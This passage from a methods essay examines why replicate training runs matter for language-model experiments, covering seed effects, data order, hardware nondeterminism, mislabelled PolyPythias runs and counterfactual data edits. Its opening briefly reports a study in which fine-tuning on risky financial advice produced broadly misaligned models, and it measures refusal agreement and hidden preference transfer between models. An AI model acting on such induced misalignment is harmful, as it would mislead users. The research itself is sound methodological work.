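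Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, repeatedly fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, changing the learning-rate schedule rather than only the seed. They looked for runs that learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned on other questions, and found no meaningful case. The largest such advantage between runs shrank as they used more test questions, which suggests that much of it was noise in the test. The outcome therefore seems fairly stable for this dataset, although a few runs would probably miss a rare exception.

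Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 or 100 answers to each question, and Domingues and colleagues sampled ten, but extra answers cannot replace extra runs.

### Safe and risky uses of seeds

Bethard reviewed 85 papers on language processing from 2015 to 2021 and sorted them by what they used random seeds for. More than half, 48, used them in a way that Bethard considers risky:

| Use of seeds | Papers | Bethard's view | Reason |
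|---|---|---|---|
| Training several models and keeping the best | 12 | Safe | The seed is a setting that developers can tune like any other |
| Combining several models by a vote | 13 | Safe | The combined predictions are usually better |
| Measuring how sensitive a method is to the seed | 12 | Safe | The claim is only about sensitivity |
| Fixing one seed for all experiments | 24 | Risky | It does not guarantee the same result, and an untuned seed can understate what a method can do |
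| Comparing methods by varying only the seed | 24 | Risky | The runs cover only a small part of what each method can produce |

Bethard's objection in the last row concerns broader claims than the comparisons of recipes across seeds in this section. To show that one architecture is better than another in general, a researcher should vary the learning rate and the other settings too, because the better architecture at one learning rate may be the worse one at another. Replicate runs are the right evidence for a claim about two exact recipes, because a recipe includes its settings. The fifteen Greek runs came closer to what Bethard recommends, because the datasets varied as well as the seeds.

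Bethard suggests comparing the best models that two architectures can produce by tuning the seed and then resampling the test questions. This shows which of the two chosen models is better, but the advantage may disappear when someone trains new ones, as Hoque and Hossain's reruns demonstrate.

The best seed's score is reliable only if the developer measures it on questions that weren't used to choose the seed. The best of ten equally good models will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above average by luck alone. Hoque and Hossain's leading entry had an error rate of 3.5%, the best of ten submissions on the test set, but new runs of the same recipe averaged 4.07%. Likewise, a developer who trains several models and releases the one with the fewest failures on a safety test should expect it to fail more often in use than in the test.

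### When each run is expensive

With a fixed budget, every replicate run replaces another experiment. In *What Makes an Efficient VLA?*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They trained 63 configurations once each. Training every configuration five times would have taken 315 runs, so they repeated only one close comparison, between their preferred design and a simpler one.

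The preferred design had a higher success rate than the simpler one with all five seeds, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. It averaged 79.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, against 77.9% and 1.5 points for the simpler design. If the ten runs are treated as independent, the 1.1-point difference is not significant (p = 0.24), and the formula gives about 33 runs per design to detect it reliably. But the two success rates rose and fell together from seed to seed. A paired test uses only the five differences, whose standard deviation is 0.46 points, and gives p = 0.006.

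Pairing by seed helps only if a seed affects both recipes in a similar way, perhaps because the training data comes in the same order for both. Researchers should decide whether to pair before looking at the results. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* also compares models within each seed, and uses its extra runs for the configuration that its conclusions rely on most.

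Sun and colleagues' main finding is that copying layers from the language model into the part that controls the arm, instead of starting that part from random values, raised the success rate by 7.1 points. This gain is much larger than the variation they measured. If runs vary by about 1.5 points, a single run per design is enough to detect an effect of this size. The advantage also appeared in all ten pairs of configurations that differed only in this choice, averaging 5.8 points. The pairs share data and some runs, so Sun and colleagues rightly do not count them as ten independent trials, but the results show that the benefit is not limited to one configuration.

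Single runs are therefore reasonable for a broad search for large effects, as long as a few repeated runs show how large an effect must be to stand out from chance variation. But the repeated runs may not be typical. Sun and colleagues ran the design with random starting values only once, and its results could vary much more than those of the two designs they repeated, as happened with Han's hedged version. They say the most important next step is to compare that design with the preferred one over several seeds.

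## What a new seed changes: initialisation, data order and hardware

In a clean counterfactual, only the factor of interest changes. Whether repeating a recipe with a new seed provides one depends on the question, even though the data, architecture and settings stay the same. A new seed is enough to measure how much a recipe's results vary, since everything left to chance should then change. Finding out whether the initialisation causes that variation takes more than a new seed, because in many training programs one seed sets both the initialisation and the data order. Even keeping the seed may not show how one particular model would have turned out after a single change to its training, because the hardware adds randomness that no seed controls.

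### Ten initialisations and ten data orders

Separate seeds for the initialisation and the data order let researchers vary one without the other. Yang and Park did this for the small geography models in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They took ten seeds that covered the whole range of results and combined each seed's initialisation with each seed's data order, which gave a ten-by-ten grid with the ten original runs on the diagonal and 90 new combinations. They pretrained every combination in full and fine-tuned it in the same way.

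Initialisations from high-scoring runs did not tend to do well with other data orders, so the good results did not come mainly from the initialisation. The correlation between a seed's original score and the average score of its initialisation with the other nine data orders was −0.12. The corresponding correlation for its data order was 0.02. The best original run scored 0.41, but its initialisation averaged 0.15 with other data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with other initialisations.

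The new combinations did no better than fresh seeds. Fourteen of the 90 (16%) scored above 0.205, the threshold for counting a model as generalising, and two (2%) reached 0.30. Among the 278 ordinary runs, 22% passed that threshold and 5% reached 0.30.

Yang and Park interpret the grid as evidence of an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Suppose one initialisation scores 0.4 with the first data order and 0.1 with the second, while another initialisation scores 0.1 and 0.4. Both initialisations and both data orders average 0.25, so neither factor has an effect on average, even though the combination of the two completely determines the score.

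With only ten seeds, the 95% intervals for the correlations are wide, from about −0.70 to 0.55 for the initialisation and from −0.62 to 0.64 for the data order, so either factor could still have a moderate effect of its own. The two results are more informative together. If the contributions simply added up, a seed could score well only with a good initialisation, a good data order or both, so at least one of the correlations would have to be clearly positive.

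The separate effects of initialisation and data order therefore cannot explain all the variation in scores, but the grid cannot show that the rest comes from an interaction between them, because each cell contains a single pretraining run. If a cell scores higher than its row and column averages suggest, that initialisation and data order may work well together, or the run may have scored high by chance and would score lower if repeated.

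Fine-tuning alone adds considerable random variation. When Yang and Park repeated it on the same pretrained model, scores had a standard deviation of 0.021, more than half of the spread between pretrained models. The best new combination scored 0.36, while the two runs it came from had scored 0.30 and 0.25. This gain may be due to chance in fine-tuning rather than a good match, since one of the strongest original models scored anywhere from 0.34 to 0.45 depending on the fine-tuning run. Pretraining even ten of the combinations a second time would give a rough estimate of how much of the apparent interaction is due to chance.

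### Five runs per condition

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, separated the effects of initialisation and data order in a larger language model. They were studying ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, and wanted to know what kind of randomness the members need. They trained a 300-million-parameter model for 16 passes over 200 million tokens of web text and measured its loss on held-out text. Five runs varied both factors, five varied only the initialisation and five varied only the data order.

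| What differed between the five runs | Standard deviation of the loss | Variance compared with the first row | 95% interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation and data order | 0.0082 | 100% | 0.0049 to 0.0236 |
| Initialisation only | 0.0076 | 86% | 0.0046 to 0.0219 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 | 77% | 0.0043 to 0.0207 |

If the two factors contributed independently, their variances would add up to the variance in the first row, where both factors were varied, but they add up to 163% of it. Independent contributions of this size would have given a standard deviation of 0.0105 in that row, and the measured value was 0.0082.

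An interaction between initialisation and data order would explain the excess. Varying only one factor measures that factor's own contribution plus the interaction, so adding the two results counts the interaction twice. On this account, the interaction contributes 63% of the variance, initialisation alone 23% and data order alone 14%.

These shares are very uncertain, because five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Two of the conditions would differ significantly only if one standard deviation were about three times the other. The results are therefore compatible with simple addition, but also with three equal standard deviations, which would be expected if even the smallest change produced a completely new outcome. Estimating each standard deviation to within about 10% would take around 50 runs per condition.

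Ensembles provide separate evidence that changing either the initialisation or the data order is enough to make models differ. Averaging several models improves on the individual models only where they make different errors. Kim and colleagues found that ensembles of models differing only in initialisation, or only in data order, gave most of the benefit of varying both, and that varying data order helped slightly more.

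Hardware probably added little to these results. Most of the project's training ran on Google's TPU processors in a mode where repeating a run gives identical numbers, and Kim and colleagues name initialisation and data order as the only sources of randomness. Most training on graphics processors does not use such a mode.

### Training again from the same seed

Chang and colleagues tested what happens when both the initialisation and the data order stay the same. Their study of refusals had shown that two models agree closely on which prompts to refuse if they come from the same pretraining run, and much less if they come from runs with different seeds. The shared seed could have explained the close agreement, so they pretrained one of the billion-parameter models twice more from the same seed. Each run took about four days on eight GPUs. They confirmed that the reruns started from the same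 parameters as the original and used the same data order.

They also trained two partial reruns. One combined the initialisation of the first released model with the data order of the second, and the other did the reverse. Together with the two released models, these form a two-by-two version of Yang and Park's grid. All the models then received the same safety training, with the examples in several different orders. Agreement is again the correlation between two models' refusal rates across prompts, corrected for measurement noise.

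| Experiment | What the two models share | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Full reruns | The same pretraining run | 0.985 |
| Full reruns | The same seed, trained separately | 0.844 |
| Full reruns | Only the recipe | 0.814 |
| Partial reruns | Only the initialisation | 0.822 |
| Partial reruns | Only the data order | 0.822 |
| Partial reruns | Neither | 0.823 |

Sharing a seed closed only about 18% of the gap between separate runs and a single run. This small advantage may not be general, because on harmless prompts, models from the same seed agreed slightly less (0.819) than models from different seeds (0.851).

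The reruns used different processors and software from the original, which could have lowered their agreement with it. But the two reruns used the same equipment and agreed with each other at only 0.851, which is not significantly different from the 0.839 between the first rerun and the original. Random variation in how one type of machine does the calculations is therefore enough to produce a largely new pattern of refusals.

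In the partial reruns, sharing either factor changed the agreement by −0.001, with 95% intervals from about −0.008 to 0.007. These intervals are misleadingly narrow because they account only for the choice of prompts, not for variation between the pretraining runs, of which there were just four. When Chang and colleagues recalculated the differences leaving out one run at a time, the standard errors were 0.04 and 0.05, so the partial reruns alone could have missed a large effect. The full reruns make a large effect unlikely, since sharing both factors raised the agreement by only 0.03.

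These results also suggest another explanation for Yang and Park's grid. If repeating a run with the same initialisation and data order gives a nearly unrelated result, the apparent interaction between the two may mostly be random variation between runs. Yang and Park used much smaller models and measured something else, so only repeated runs of the same combinations in their grid could show whether this explanation is right.

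### How rounding errors grow

The variation in the reruns begins with the tiny rounding differences described earlier. To measure how quickly these affect a model, Chang and colleagues started three runs of a billion-parameter model from the same seed, with the same code and settings, and compared the parameters after each step. They calculated the relative distance between two runs by dividing the length of the difference between their parameters by the length of one run's parameters.

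After the first step, almost every block of parameters already differed between runs, at a relative distance of about 0.0000025. After 100 steps the distance was about 0.02, nearly 8,000 times as large, equivalent to doubling about every eight steps. The training log recorded the loss to only four digits, so the losses looked identical until somewhere between step 7 and step 26. The differences probably arise in the part of the calculation that trains the attention heads, which adds numbers in a varying order, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

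The differences grow because each update depends on the current parameters. Two runs with slightly different parameters calculate slightly different updates, which move the parameters further apart, so the next updates differ more. This growth is limited because two unrelated sets of parameters of equal length lie at a relative distance of about √2 (1.41). By step 2,500, the first full rerun was 86% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would be. At the end of training its distance was 1.34, compared with 1.42 for two different seeds.

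Even so, all these runs ended up about equally good at predicting text. After the first 10,000 steps, the loss of both reruns stayed within about 0.01 of the average for the three released runs.

Early in training, however, the loss can differ considerably between runs with the same seed, so a mismatch does not prove that someone copied a recipe incorrectly. Before training the large models, Chang and colleagues repeated a smaller released run and expected its prediction error to match the original within 1% on each of eleven collections of text, but the largest difference was 4.7%. They then repeated their own run with the same seed, code and settings, and the two repeats differed by up to 15.6% early in training, so the 1% limit had been too strict.

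Software that removes hardware variation makes a run exactly repeatable, but it doesn't remove the need for replicate runs. Suppose a developer deletes one sentence from the training data and repeats the run in a deterministic mode. Every difference between the two models then results from the deletion. But deleting any other sentence might have changed the model just as much, since any small difference can grow during training. This single pair of runs would therefore show almost nothing about the effect of that sentence's content. To measure that effect, the developer needs several runs with the sentence and several without it.

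Fine-tuning can be much more stable than pretraining. When Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training of 12 models with the same seeds, the new models agreed almost perfectly with the originals. The parameters of each new model and its original were about a quarter as far apart as those of models trained on the safety examples in different orders. The seed therefore largely determined the outcome, probably because fine-tuning starts from a trained model and changes its parameters much less than pretraining does.

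### Released models that did not match their labels

Most researchers cannot afford to pretrain models, so they rely on released ones. PolyPythias includes 160-million-parameter runs meant to separate the effects of initialisation and data order. Three "weight-seed" runs should differ from the original Pythia model only in initialisation, three "data-seed" runs only in data order, and the "full-seed" runs in both. Tang and colleagues needed these distinctions to study how preferences pass between models, and they checked the released files for the first three runs of each kind.

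| Released runs | Stated difference from the original | What the check found |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-seed 1–3 | Initialisation only | The same initialisation and data order; only the optimiser's memory of one step differs |
| Data-seed 1–3 | Data order only | The same initialisation and new data orders, but not those of the full-seed runs with the same numbers |
| Full-seed 1–3 | Both | New initialisations, as stated |

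Tang and colleagues checked the initialisation by comparing the first two saved copies of each run. At step 0, the weight-seed runs had new random parameters, as intended. At step 1, their parameters were identical to the original model's, so something had overwritten the new ones. If only the step 1 file was wrong, the finished models could still have come from the step 0 parameters. The team ruled this out using rows of the token table that no text uses. Training only shrinks these rows, and in all three finished models they were exact scaled copies of the rows at step 1.

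The weight-seed runs are still not identical to the original. The optimiser, which turns each calculated improvement into an update, keeps a running average of past steps. That average included the first step, which was calculated from parameters that were later overwritten, and this slightly changed the updates that followed. By the end of training, it had moved the three models' parameters about as far from the original as a completely new data order did in the data-seed runs.

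Tang and colleagues used rare tokens to check whether runs shared a data order. A token's row in the embedding table hardly changes until the token appears in training, so the unchanged rows in an early copy show which tokens the model has not yet met. Two runs with the same data order should have the same unchanged rows. The data-seed runs matched neither the original nor any of the full-seed runs they checked. Comparing data-seed 1 with the original is therefore a fair test of data order, but comparing it with full-seed 1 does not test initialisation, because those two runs have different data orders despite being described as sharing one.

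To get the missing comparison, they trained two new models with new initialisations and the original data order. They also repeated the original run twice from its own seed, once with the old version of the training code and once with a newer version, to check that their equipment gave similar results. The repeat with the newer code behaved unlike the other models because its learning rate followed a different schedule, even though the settings had the same names and values. The old code reaches its lowest learning rate at about step 115,000 of 143,000, while the new code reaches it only at the end.

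The repeat with the old code behaved much more like the original during pretraining. But preferences passed between the two only about as strongly as between models with the same initialisation and different data orders, and far less strongly than between two copies of one model. In the refusal reruns, too, training again from the same seed gave a largely new model.

Initialisation seems to matter for this kind of transfer, which was much stronger between models that shared an initialisation. It had no detectable effect on which prompts a model refused, so its influence depends on what one measures.

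### What the labels mean for later studies

A wrong label is hard to notice from a model's behaviour. The clear differences between the original Pythia model and the three weight-seed runs come from one disturbed step, amplified over the rest of training, but someone comparing the models could easily attribute them to the initialisation. Any study that used these runs to measure how much the initialisation contributes should repeat that analysis with correctly labelled models.

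Studies that only needed several different runs are much less affected. Yang and Park tested part of their theory on ten Pythia runs at each of two sizes, and van der Wal and colleagues compared ten runs per size when they introduced PolyPythias. In both studies, the whole seed differed from run to run.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studies how Pythia models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". Early in training, the models go through a phase in which they favour the repeated name, "John", and are correct less than half the time. To check that this was not peculiar to one run, Dahiya and Blondin examined nine 160-million-parameter PolyPythias runs that changed the seed, the data order or the initialisation. Accuracy fell below 50% in all nine, with an average low of 27.7%.

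The main finding still holds, because the runs with a new seed do have new initialisations and show the same dip. The data-seed runs also support it. But the runs labelled as having only a new initialisation started from the original parameters, so they are not evidence that the dip persists when the initialisation changes. The nine runs therefore have fewer independent starting points than labelled. This matters less here than it would for a small effect or one seen in only some runs, because the dip is large and appeared in every run.

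A researcher can check a label within minutes by comparing the first saved copies of the two runs, if the developers released them. When repeating an old run, comparing the learning rate at every step is also worthwhile, because matching settings did not guarantee matching learning rates in Tang and colleagues' case.

### When pairing by seed helps

Comparing two recipes seed by seed, as in the robot-arm study, removes noise only if a seed affects both in a similar way. If single runs of both recipes have a standard deviation of σ and their scores have a correlation of ρ across seeds, the difference between the averages of n runs has a standard error of

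σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0, the variance is the same as for separate runs. With ρ = 0.9, it falls to a tenth of that, so one matched pair gives as precise an estimate as ten pairs of separate runs.

Pairing has a small disadvantage because a paired test estimates the noise from n differences instead of 2n separate scores, which makes the estimate less certain and widens the confidence interval. Pairing gives a narrower interval overall only if the correlation between paired scores exceeds about 0.58 with three seeds, 0.31 with five or 0.14 with ten.

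In the robot-arm study, the standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.97 between the two designs, so pairing removed nearly all the noise. The true correlation is uncertain with five seeds, but it is probably above 0.5.

Such a high correlation is unlikely in pretraining on ordinary hardware. In the refusal study, two runs of the same recipe from the same seed shared about 18% of the variation that distinguishes one pretraining run from another. Runs of two different recipes will usually share less. Even sharing 18% would reduce the standard error from this source by only about 10%.

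A change to the training recipe can also change what the seed does, so two runs with the same seed may not share a data order or initial weights. If a developer removes 100 of 10,000 training examples, the same seed will usually shuffle the remaining 9,900 into an entirely different order. If the developer widens the network's layers, the same sequence of random numbers fills different parameters. To keep the data order comparable, the developer could shuffle the full set first and then remove the examples.

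Pairing is more promising when two recipes differ only in fine-tuning, because both can start from the same pretrained model. If the pretraining run affects both recipes equally, its effect cancels out of the comparison. With the variation measured in the refusal study, this would lower the standard error of a comparison with one model per recipe from 4.9 points to 3.0. If the recipes share their data, using the same order of examples could lower the standard error further.

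The difference between two fine-tuning recipes can depend on the pretrained model, so comparing them on a single model is not enough for a general claim. It is better to fine-tune several pretrained models with both recipes. Chang and colleagues used this design to check whether their main result depended on one set of safety data. They trained the same three pretrained models on two sets of safety examples, using the same two seeds for each. Sharing a pretraining run raised agreement between models by 0.175 with the first set and 0.178 with the second.

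## When randomising the training data is not a clean comparison

To find out what the training data contribute to a behaviour, researchers have to change the data and train again. There are four common ways to do this, and each can change more than the researcher intends:

| Operation | Intended change | What else can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the same examples | When the model meets each text | Which documents share a training sequence, and where long documents are split |
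| Training on random subsets | Whether a particular example is present | The number of training steps or repeats, and how many near-duplicates of the example remain |
| Replacing some examples | One feature of the text | Any other feature of the replacements, such as topic, length or word frequency |
| Changing the whole corpus | Where the text comes from | Nearly everything, including topics, document lengths, duplicates and repeats |

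### Reordering and packing

Documents vary in length, but language models train on sequences of a fixed length. Developers therefore join documents end to end and cut the result into equal pieces, a step called packing. A packed sequence, as *SkyLadder* (2025) defines it, can begin and end with only part of a document.

The program that trained the PolyPythias models shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens. Suppose three documents have 1,500, 1,000 and 800 tokens. In that order, the first sequence holds the whole 1,500-token document and the start of the next. If the 800-token document comes first and the 1,500-token document second, only 1,249 tokens of the second document fit. The model then has to predict the other 251 in a new sequence, without the earlier tokens as context. A new data seed therefore changes the contents of the sequences as well as their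 order, which is why van der Wal and colleagues prefer the term "batch composition" to "data order".

Packing also affects what a model can use to make its predictions, because with standard attention a token can attend to an unrelated document earlier in the same sequence (*Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, 2026). In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) trained models on Wikipedia articles and asked questions that require facts from several of them. A model with 3 billion parameters answered 57% correctly after training with one article per sequence, 68% with six and 63% with ten. However, the articles in a sequence were related, and packing more of them also meant training on more text before the loss levelled off. A new PolyPythias seed only changes which random documents end up together,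 so its effect is probably much smaller.

A researcher who wants to vary only the order can pack the documents once and shuffle the finished sequences. Limiting attention to one document at a time is not enough, because the points where documents are cut still change. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) limits attention in this way, but it also picks new cutting points for long documents on every pass through the data.

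Even with fixed sequences, reordering changes when the model is trained on each one. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far each sequence moved a model towards its final parameters. Literature contributed relatively more early in training, and science and technology contributed more later. A random shuffle spreads every subject over all of training, so the timing should matter more for individual documents than for whole subjects. Position seems to have little effect on memorisation. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) found that the sequences a 12-billion-parameter model could reproduce were spread evenly over the training order.

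### Estimating the effect of one example

The obvious way to measure one example's effect is to train one model with it and one without. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, rejected this method because random variation between two runs drowns out the effect, and because every example needs its own pair of models. They adapted an approach that Feldman had proposed in 2020 for classifiers, which is to train many models on random subsets of the data. Each model then counts as a "with" model for the examples in its subset and as a "without" model for all the others. The effect of example x is

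E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S],

where S is a random subset, A(S) is a model trained on it, and M is the model's performance on x. Both averages cover the choice of the other examples as well as the randomness of training. Zhang and colleagues used the share of next tokens that a model predicts correctly as M, and called the difference counterfactual memorisation.

For each of three text collections, researchers trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. About 100 models were trained on any given document and 300 were not. If single models vary with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of a document's estimated effect is σ√(1/100 + 1/300), or 0.12σ, compared with 1.41σ for a single pair of models, one trained with the document and one without. Matching that precision would take about 150 pairs for every document.

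Unusual texts, such as an old press release in capital letters, had the highest scores, up to about 0.65. A stock-market article written from a template scored only 0.04, because the models learned almost the same words from many other articles.

Models trained on random subsets of the data differ because of both the choice of examples and the randomness in training. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) separates these effects by training at least two models on each subset and applying the same kind of subtraction that separates the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning in a nested design.

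The ratio of seed variance to data variance, λ, was 3.43 for a small image classifier, 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. With one model per subset, the seed would account for 77%, 16% and 28% of the variance. Seed noise also affects tests of methods that predict the effect of data without retraining. It divides the correlation between predictions and results by √(1 + λ/R), where R is the number of models per subset. For the image classifier, even perfect predictions would show a correlation of only 0.48 with one model per subset, and 0.77 with five.

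Leaving out single examples can also work if there are enough runs. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 runs of a small GPT-2 to measure the effects of 50 examples. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all 1,024 sequences and 50 others that each left out one sequence. Models with the same seed shared the same initialisation, data order and batches. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that independent seeds can also work, at least for a small network, if each average includes enough runs. *TRAP* (2026) shows that even a single pair of models trained on random halves of the data gives an unbiased, though very noisy, estimate for every example at once.

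### Near-duplicates

Removing a document may not remove its content, because copies can remain elsewhere. If each document enters a subset with probability r, the share of "without" models that still contain at least one of k copies is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

If a text has one other copy in the data, a random quarter of the data has a 25% chance of including that copy. The chance of including at least one copy rises to 68% with four copies and 94% with ten. These copies help the models trained without the original text, so the measured effect shrinks. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the score and the number of near-duplicates among the roughly 38,000 news articles that had them.

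Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, created near-duplicates on purpose. They fine-tuned 1,000 language models on random halves of a set of questions and answers. In that set, 1,000 records were unique and another 100 each had four near-copies with one token of the answer changed. Including a record in training lowered the model's loss on it by an average of 1.41 if it was unique, but only 0.50 if it had near-copies. Yet the models reproduced the answers of records with near-copies much more closely, with an average similarity score of 0.36 compared with 0.07 for unique records.

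About 94% of the models without one of these records still had at least one near-copy. If a single near-copy had been a perfect substitute, the effect would have fallen to about 6% of its value for unique records, but it fell only to 35%. The 35% figure is correct for the effect of removing one copy, but misleading as a measure of how well the model has memorised the text. To measure memorisation, it would be better to include or leave out all the near-duplicates together, as one example.

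Finding all the training text that helps a model complete a given sequence is difficult. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. They deleted these sequences from the training data and trained again from scratch, and the new model still completed about 40% of them. Those sequences had near-duplicates or short overlaps elsewhere in the data, or were easy to predict, such as counting. When they also deleted text that matched only in part, the figure fell to about 1%. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), overlapping text had helped models memorise 177 email addresses. Removing that text and retraining ended the memorisation of all but ten.

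### Removing text under a fixed token budget

With less data, a developer must either train for fewer steps or repeat the remaining text more often. Biderman and colleagues trained one version of the Pythia models on the full Pile and another on the Pile without near-duplicates, both for about 300 billion tokens. The full Pile has 334 billion tokens, so training covers about 90% of it once. The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion, so training covers it about 1.45 times. A document that never had a duplicate therefore appears about 1.6 times as often, on average, in the deduplicated models' training.

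Comparing the two versions thus measures the combined effect of removing duplicates and repeating everything else. Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from deduplication. They also found no evidence that the second pass harmed benchmark scores, so the extra repetition probably didn't offset a large benefit, though it could have offset a smaller one.

The same budget may affect PolyPythias, which uses the full Pile. If each seed's shuffle determines which tenth of the corpus goes unused, two runs nominally trained on the same data leave out different documents.

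The random-subset method avoids part of this problem because all subsets are the same size, so models train for equally long with or without a given example. The results still depend on how many times a model trains on each example. Zhang and colleagues trained each model for 60 passes over its subset, and memorisation increased with the number of passes, so their scores are poor estimates for a large model that trains on most texts once.

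### Three sets of control data

Editing the data in place avoids most changes in length and packing. Biderman and colleagues did this to test whether more feminine pronouns in the training text would reduce gender bias. They returned to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training and repeated the remaining 7% with the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. They did this at four model sizes, and at one size they also ran a version that changed the last 21%. They describe one retrained model for each of these five conditions.

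Measured bias fell at every size on both benchmarks. If the edit had no effect, bias would still fall at all four sizes on a given benchmark one time in 16, so the direction alone is suggestive but not conclusive. The claim that larger models respond more strongly is less certain, because it compares single runs and gender-bias scores varied considerably across the PolyPythias runs. Continuing training several times from the same checkpoint on the original text would show how much the scores change without the edit.

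Besides weakening stereotypes, the edit makes feminine pronouns more common everywhere, including in passages about men. A model that simply preferred "she" would choose the stereotyped pronoun for a nurse but not for a carpenter, so its score on a balanced test would move towards 50% even if it had learned nothing new about either job. The experiment is therefore a better test of pronoun frequency, which Biderman and colleagues set out to study, than of the link between gender and occupation.

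Tang and colleagues used placebo documents in experiments where a student learns from a teacher's next-token probabilities instead of its numbers. They gave teachers a preference for bears by fine-tuning them on about 8,000 invented documents that mention in passing how popular bears are. They trained control teachers on documents from the same generator that mention a neutral detail instead, such as a lighthouse on a uniform badge. Each placebo document matched a bear document in type of text, narrative voice and length.

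Besides lacking the preference for bears, the placebos mention no animals and contain no words of liking or popularity. Some of the difference between the two kinds of teacher could therefore come from frequent mentions of bears, with or without praise. When Tang and colleagues removed the statements of preference from all the bear documents, almost no preference passed to the students. But if those statements were also the main sentences that named bears, this test does not separate the effect of praise from the effect of mentions. Documents that mention bears without praising them would separate the two, and documents that praise another animal would show whether the preference is specific to bears.

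Tang and colleagues also filtered the two sets unevenly, keeping about 8,000 of 10,000 bear documents but only 8,000 of 60,000 placebo documents. Such a strict filter may favour certain topics, and matching on length and type of text would not correct this.

The geography study, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, has the cleanest control of the three. Its control corpus never connects cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, and no model trained on it generalised. Because the researchers generated every statement themselves, they could be sure that no near-duplicate or overlooked document contained such a connection.

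This corpus also removes practice with the long distances between the two groups, so the control models might have failed because they had never handled such values. Yang and Park fine-tuned a control model on all seven pretraining tasks with cities from both groups, which supplied the missing practice. None of the 25 runs passed the threshold for generalising. When inspected, the control models had a separate map for each group, with little to determine where one lay relative to the other. Both results support the intended explanation.

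### How closely control data should match

When control data differ from the original data in topic, length and style, the two groups of models will almost certainly differ in some way, but researchers cannot tell which feature of the data is responsible. Ecological null models with too few constraints have the same weakness.

Control data can also be too similar to the original data. In the opening example, the company replaced conversations that cite imaginary books with similar ones citing real books. Suppose the models actually learn to invent sources because the assistant gives a title in every answer, whether or not it knows one. The assistant does the same in the replacements, so the control models would invent sources as well, and the company might wrongly conclude that the original conversations weren't responsible. This is the training-data version of the Narcissus effect, in which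 a null model already contains the process it is supposed to leave out.

The company could use two sets of controls, one with real books and one with the same questions but no citations. If only the second set reduces the problem, the habit of citing is the likely cause. If both reduce it equally, the imaginary books are a more likely cause.

For gender and occupation, a researcher could borrow the ecologists' method more directly by shuffling which passages use masculine and which use feminine pronouns, while keeping the total number of each. This would break the link between gender and occupation without making either gender more common. It would also break other links, such as the one between a person's name and pronoun, so the researcher might limit the shuffle to passages about unnamed people.

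### Replicate runs on one corpus

Replicate runs do not show whether a finding holds for other data. All ten PolyPythias runs at each size learned from the Pile, so their shared learning phases are well established for that corpus and training recipe, but another corpus could produce different ones. The same applies to the shift from literature to science that Nishida and colleagues found in 18 model configurations, which were all trained on versions of the Pile. Zhang and colleagues' results have somewhat broader support, since the distribution of memorisation scores had a similar shape in all three of their text collections.

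In the refusal study by Chang and colleagues, data recipes differed from one another (by 3.5 points) about as much as single models did from their recipe's average (3.44 points). To estimate the average refusal rate over many corpora of this kind, a researcher could train ten models on one corpus, with a standard error of √(3.5² + 3.44²/10), or 3.7 points. Training one model on each of ten corpora reduces the standard error to √((3.5² + 3.44²)/10), or 1.6 points. For a claim about a single corpus, all ten models should use that corpus, which gives a standard error of 1.1 points.

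Training on several random subsets of one corpus can show whether a result depends on which documents happened to enter the training set. It cannot replace training on other corpora, because every subset has roughly the same mixture of topics, styles and errors.
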